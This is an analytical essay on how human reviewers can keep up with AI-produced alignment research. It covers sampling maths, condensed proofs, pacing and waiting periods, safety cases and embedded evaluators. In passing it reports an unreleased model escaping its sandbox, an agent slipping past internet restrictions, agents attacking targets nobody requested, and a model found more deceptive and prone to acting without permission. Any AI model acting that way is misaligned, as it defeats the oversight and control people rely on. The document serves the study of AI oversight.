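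Some safety properties have exact definitions. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person in the data. Kulkarni's AI agent constructed a counterexample with only three items, which exposed a flaw in an earlier proof that a certain method had this property. A separate test showed that the software also failed to provide the promised privacy. A reviewer can confirm such a small counterexample in minutes, even though the people who wrote the original proof had missed the problem.

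Formal proofs could also be used on ordinary software. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that engineers already use them to confirm that chip designs work, and that French researchers have used them to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. A laboratory could prove that a scoring script follows its written rule or that a sandbox program never opens a network connection. The proof would cover only what is in the statement being proved. A proof about the program alone would have missed the configuration error behind Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents.

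No theorem answers the central question in a safety assessment, which is what such facts imply about a model that nobody can test in full. Proofs still save reviewers time, though perhaps not much. If proofs replaced a tenth of the review work, the same people could handle about 11% more output, which would delay the backlog in the earlier example by less than three weeks.

### Condensing a body of research

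Within a week of Alpöge's release, Anthropic researchers had shortened the proof to about 76,000 lines. Luke Sernau, who led the work, published the short version in the *grh-lean* repository. The evidence for it is slightly weaker than for the original because the published checks come from the team that wrote it, but anyone can repeat those checks. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, while the short version takes one or two hours on an ordinary computer, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

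Volunteers had already tried to shrink the original by deleting code that the final theorem did not use. This would have saved at most 8%, and their reduced version never compiled. The final argument made up only 6.6% of the code, but most of the rest built tools it depended on. Sernau's team had Claude unfold the definitions into one long chain of steps, simplify across what had been separate files, and fold the result up again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. At a minute a line, 76,000 lines would take one person about 32 working weeks to read. No mathematician had done so by late November, and no paper explained the proof.

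The UK AI Security Institute has similarly proposed condensing alignment research, which it calls compactification. Agents would reduce a large body of results to something short enough for people to judge. In mathematics, a checker confirms that the short version still proves the same theorem. Alignment research has no such test, so a laboratory would need another way to score what the agents produce.

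One possible score measures how much of the record's value survives. Suppose reviewers have to predict which of 150 training methods will still work on a larger model. With no reading they get 50% right, after 100 hours with the full record 80%, and after five hours with a digest 75%. The digest has then preserved five sixths of the benefit:

value preserved = (digest − no reading) / (full record − no reading) = (75 − 50) / (80 − 50) ≈ 0.83

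Reviewers would spend 95% less time reading and learn 17% less. The score has to depend on what later happened to the methods, because a digest that matched the verdicts of people who had read everything could be repeating their mistakes.

Rewarding shortness as well could be a mistake, because the shortest version is not always the easiest to read. Sernau's team also released a more readable edition of the proof, which has a guide for human readers and about 300,000 lines of code, roughly four times the length of the compact edition. An agent rewarded for brevity might invent concepts that save space but mean nothing to its readers. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written safety assessments to drift towards unfamiliar concepts and structures.

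Omission is harder to detect. In the earlier honesty experiment, a digest could truthfully report that the model gave honest answers 97% of the time but leave out that every customer had the product manual. A reviewer with the full record might have noticed. The digest would lose points for the omission only if somebody asked a question that depended on it. A laboratory could have two different models condense the same record and send reviewers to the places where the digests disagree. That would catch careless omissions, but not facts that both models leave out as unimportant.

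Condensing can also make some problems easier to see. If ten papers rely on the same theory, a good digest states the theory once and shows that all ten findings depend on it, so reviewers know to check it first. But a digest that goes beyond deleting and summarising contains new arguments, as the short proof did, and in alignment research people would have to review those too.

### What a random sample can detect

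Reviewers can also leave the research as it is and read a random part of it. Let p be the share of results that contain a serious error, and s the chance that a reviewer spots such an error when she reads the result. Each result in the sample then exposes an error with probability ps and fails to with probability 1 − ps. If the results are independent, all n of them fail to expose one with probability (1 − ps)ⁿ, so

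chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

If 1% of results contain errors and reviewers read 300 with perfect judgement, their chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If they spot only one error in ten, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%.

The formula does not include the total amount of research, so a sample of 300 works as well for a million results as for 10,000, much as an opinion poll does not need more respondents in a larger country. In the backlog example, the team of five could read 300 results in six weeks, no matter how much the agents produced in the meantime.

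Reviewers who are worse at spotting errors can compensate by reading more, but only if they miss errors by chance. They may instead be unable to recognise a certain kind of error, however much they read. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they spot such errors one time in five and a 50% chance that they never do. They spot one in ten on average, but reading more helps only in the first case.

| Results sampled (1% contain errors) | Every error spotted | One in ten spotted, by luck | Even chance of one in five or none |
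|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 9% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 23% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 43% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 50% |

In the last column the chance cannot rise above 50%, because reading more does not help reviewers who cannot recognise the error. In that case, critics and better training for reviewers help more than larger samples.

A sample with no detected errors is also weaker evidence if reviewers miss some errors. After 300 results without a detected error, a team that spots every error can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of results are wrong. A team that spots one error in ten can be equally confident only that no more than 10% are wrong. The laboratory therefore has to measure s, the share of errors its reviewers spot, for example by planting known errors among the results. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so the measured figure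 is probably too high.

Reviewing a sample can reveal errors but leave most of them in place. If 1% of 10,000 results are wrong, a random sample of 300 contains three of the 100 bad results on average. The other 97 stay in use unless the reviewers can trace them to a common cause. Errors are much easier to find and trace when many results share a visible fault. If a broken scoring script has spoiled a fifth of the results, and a reviewer can recognise the damage, a random sample of 14 will include an affected result about 95% of the time.

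### One flaw among ten thousand

Sampling works badly when a single flaw matters. If one result among 10,000 contains the mistake that makes the next model look safe, a sample of 300 includes it 3% of the time. If reviewers spot such mistakes one time in ten, they find it 0.3% of the time. The volume of research matters here, since with the same sample size, ten times as many results make the chance ten times smaller. To have a 95% chance of even reading the flawed result, the team would have to read 9,500 of the 10,000.

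Whether one flaw can do this much damage depends on how a laboratory uses the research. A few bad experiments barely change a finding that a training method improves honesty by 20 points on average over thousands of experiments. But if a laboratory is relying on its tests finding no sign of scheming, the whole assessment may depend on the one test that was able to find it.

Reviewers can improve their odds of finding a decisive flaw by concentrating on the results that an assessment depends on most. If the laboratory lists 400 such results and reviewers read 300 of them, they have a 75% chance of reading the flawed result if it is on the list, instead of 3%. That chance stays the same however many other results the laboratory produces. If there is a 20% chance that the flawed result is not on the list, the chance of reading it drops to 60%. Reviewers could spend some of their time on a random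 sample of the other results to check whether the list leaves out too much.

If the agents draw up the list, they may leave out a result because they failed to understand its importance, and the reviewers would have little reason to look for it. If people draw it up, they need to know how the findings fit together, which takes the kind of understanding that Kontorovich did not yet have of the Riemann proof.

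## Slowing AI research to the speed of human review

A laboratory can also make its agents wait for human reviewers. In the backlog model, this slows the agents' output without changing the reviewers' capacity. When the illustrative agents doubled their output every eight months instead of every four, the five reviewers gained as much time as they would have by reading five times as fast.

In the autumn of 2026, several heads of AI companies endorsed the general idea under the name "pacing". Pacing adjusts the speed of AI development to what institutions can handle, rather than stopping it as a pause would. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so supporters and opponents often argue about different things. Anthropic and OpenAI have each since proposed a version specific enough to test against the backlog.

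### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democratic countries agree on common standards and limits before seeking an understanding with authoritarian governments.

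Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time, as they can from today's. He believes that if a slowdown gave developers another year or two, and they used it for alignment research, they could greatly reduce the risk. The benefit depends on that research, and AI systems will do much of it.

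The second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlines a law that would require frontier companies to assess the risks of each new model before training it or using it internally, submit to mandatory testing, and give evaluators roughly the access an employee has. A government agency could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. The essay suggests no values for these thresholds, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out.

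The remaining element is a waiting period, meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without people intervening or understanding. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to make future frontier models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and safety work would be exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helped build the next one.

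Anthropic has begun a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Anthropic may lengthen the period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Anthropic has also moved pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and that he will extend it if he is not satisfied by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is using the delay to move more than 100 others. It also reports that Anthropic has fixed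 over 18,000 security problems, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and is improving its training data and tasks.

One item on Mathur's list resembles gated research. Before adding a major new algorithm to training, Anthropic assesses whether it is safe and whether people could still monitor a model trained with it. The other measures may well make the next model safer, but they do not reduce the amount of research that nobody has read.

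### What a waiting period is worth to reviewers

The 14-day trial covers only capability research, so Anthropic can use a new model for alignment research from the first day. The exemption is sensible, because a wait meant to let safety work catch up should not stop that work. But although evaluators get more time with each new model, there is no limit on the volume of AI-produced alignment research. That volume could rise if the company shifts agents and computing power to alignment during the wait, or if the staff it has moved there direct agents of their own.

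In the backlog example, a year after output overtook the team, about 6,200 units of research were waiting and the five reviewers could check 50 a week. The table shows how far the reviewers would get through the backlog in each waiting period, first if the agents stopped producing alignment research throughout, then if they kept doubling their output every four months.

| Length of wait | Units checked | Share of the backlog cleared if production stops | Backlog afterwards if production continues |
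|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's trial) | 100 | under 2% | 6,900 |
| 6 weeks (the pretraining delay) | 300 | 5% | 8,600 |
| 60 days | 430 | 7% | 9,800 |
| 90 days | 640 | 10% | 12,200 |

Even with every agent idle, 90 days would leave nine tenths of the work unread. With the agents running, the backlog would roughly double.

A waiting period is more useful to a team that reads selectively. In the example of a safety assessment that depends mainly on 400 results, the five reviewers would need eight weeks to read them all. A 60-day wait would be just long enough, while a 14-day wait would let them read a quarter of the list. This assumes that the list is right, that the results exist when the wait begins, and that half a day per result is enough. Judging what the results mean together could take much longer, since METR's staff still disagreed after eleven weeks at Anthropic.

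A wait also slows the growth of output, because each new generation of agents arrives later. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In his group's forecasting model, a 60-to-90-day wait on every improvement in an AI model, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are the middle values of wide ranges.

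If the output of alignment research also slipped by two months, the team in the example would gain as much as it would from reading 1.4 times as fast or adding two colleagues. A two-week slip would help less than adding half a colleague. In the same model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

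The exemption for safety work also requires someone to decide what counts as safety work. Much of it looks like ordinary machine learning, so a new model might spend its first two weeks on an alignment project that also taught the company how to train better models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account of the essay, criticises Anthropic for drawing this line itself and for not saying that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of what the new model did. Such a log would also help reviewers by recording how much alignment research the model produced during the wait.

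A laboratory could instead base its limit on review capacity, either by capping its agents' alignment output at the 50 units a week that its people can check or by admitting only checked results to a safety assessment. By the earlier calculation, five people would still finish about 11 times as much research as they could without AI. But safety work would fall further behind if capability research continued without a cap, so the cap would need to be combined with something like Amodei's waiting period.

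### Safety cases and pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI has relied more on evidence than on fixed waits. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which internal tests had found to be more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without the user's permission (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

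On 29 September OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case for training a frontier model, as operators do in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling safety cases "an aspirational north star", and OpenAI admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. They include manual checks of training data alongside checks by AI agents, and a monitor that alerts a person on call and pauses the run when it detects misbehaviour.

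According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company was using safety cases and required a safety review before moving a model from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It calls for limits on how far superintelligence can surpass people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* explains that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, starting with evidence that people can still monitor the model. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and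 human capabilities grow, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Of the companies' proposals, this one ties the pace most closely to what people can follow, but it gives no numbers.

Under a calendar rule, the next step goes ahead after 90 days whether or not anyone has finished reading. If a safety case must be reviewed first, training waits for as long as the review takes. But the company's schedule then depends on its reviewers, who will feel pressure to finish and may check less closely, as reviewers did at the software company He and colleagues studied.

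The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a company will sometimes stop when its tests give bad results. It offers little evidence about cases where tests give falsely good results, as Anthropic's did before the company released Mythos 5. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. For now he would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which an inspector could measure without judging whether any alignment result is true.

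### More reviewers or more independent ones

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes sit alongside the staff. In September, Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and OpenAI followed. Amodei would have them verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Only part of the last task involves reviewing research.

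Their numbers are also small. If METR's team of about two and a half people joined the five illustrative reviewers and only checked research, the combined group could handle 75 units a week instead of 50. Research output would overtake them a little over two months later than it would overtake the five alone.

The outsiders could do more by checking the company's reviewers. Say the company's five reviewers have approved 1,000 results, and the outsiders recheck a random 50, which would take two and a half people two weeks. If they find serious errors in five of the 50, about 10% of the approved results are probably wrong, although with so small a sample the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The company would learn that its approvals are much less reliable than it thought. Its own reviewers could not easily discover this by rereading their work, and they would have less reason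 to publish it.

For such a check, evaluators need to see the research. Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but says that neither company has given evaluators full employee-like access, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Evaluators also need to be independent. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that outside auditors come from the same AI safety movement as Anthropic and would extend its influence over competitors. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's risk report is evidence against the strongest version of this charge. But METR also used Claude in its analysis, and an evaluator who relies on the company's own model may miss the same problems the model misses.

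### Critics who want more, and critics who want none

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the 14 days are far too little. He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI from taking control. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by only 84 days, even if nobody made progress during them. For the team in the example, that is enough time to check 600 units, just under a tenth of the backlog. Lifland's estimates for the same wait are shorter, at two to four weeks, presumably because research continues with older systems in his model. Häggström's main complaint is moral. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whether or not its rivals follow.

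Amodei argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks this, or of how he would discover that he was wrong. Anthropic could learn that its approach had failed only if somebody reviewing the evidence could still recognise the failure.

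Mowshowitz supports required risk assessments and tests but worries that they will be ineffective, since a company could probably game a risk report if it wanted to. Lifland welcomes the waiting period and would make it longer. He does not expect a year or two to be enough to learn how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing safety research. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States sought an agreement with China.

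Others reject legal limits altogether. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei's plan moves the danger to the regulator, whose officials nobody has aligned, and that large companies would write the rules to suit themselves. His objection is stronger against an agency that can block a model on its own judgement than against a fixed waiting period, which leaves officials little to decide beyond its length. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that officials in Washington called the September plan a hoax.

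Opponents also say that American rules would give Chinese companies the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that those companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. The delay of two to five months that Lifland's model predicts from Amodei's law would be shorter than the current lead, but the many years he thinks necessary would be longer.
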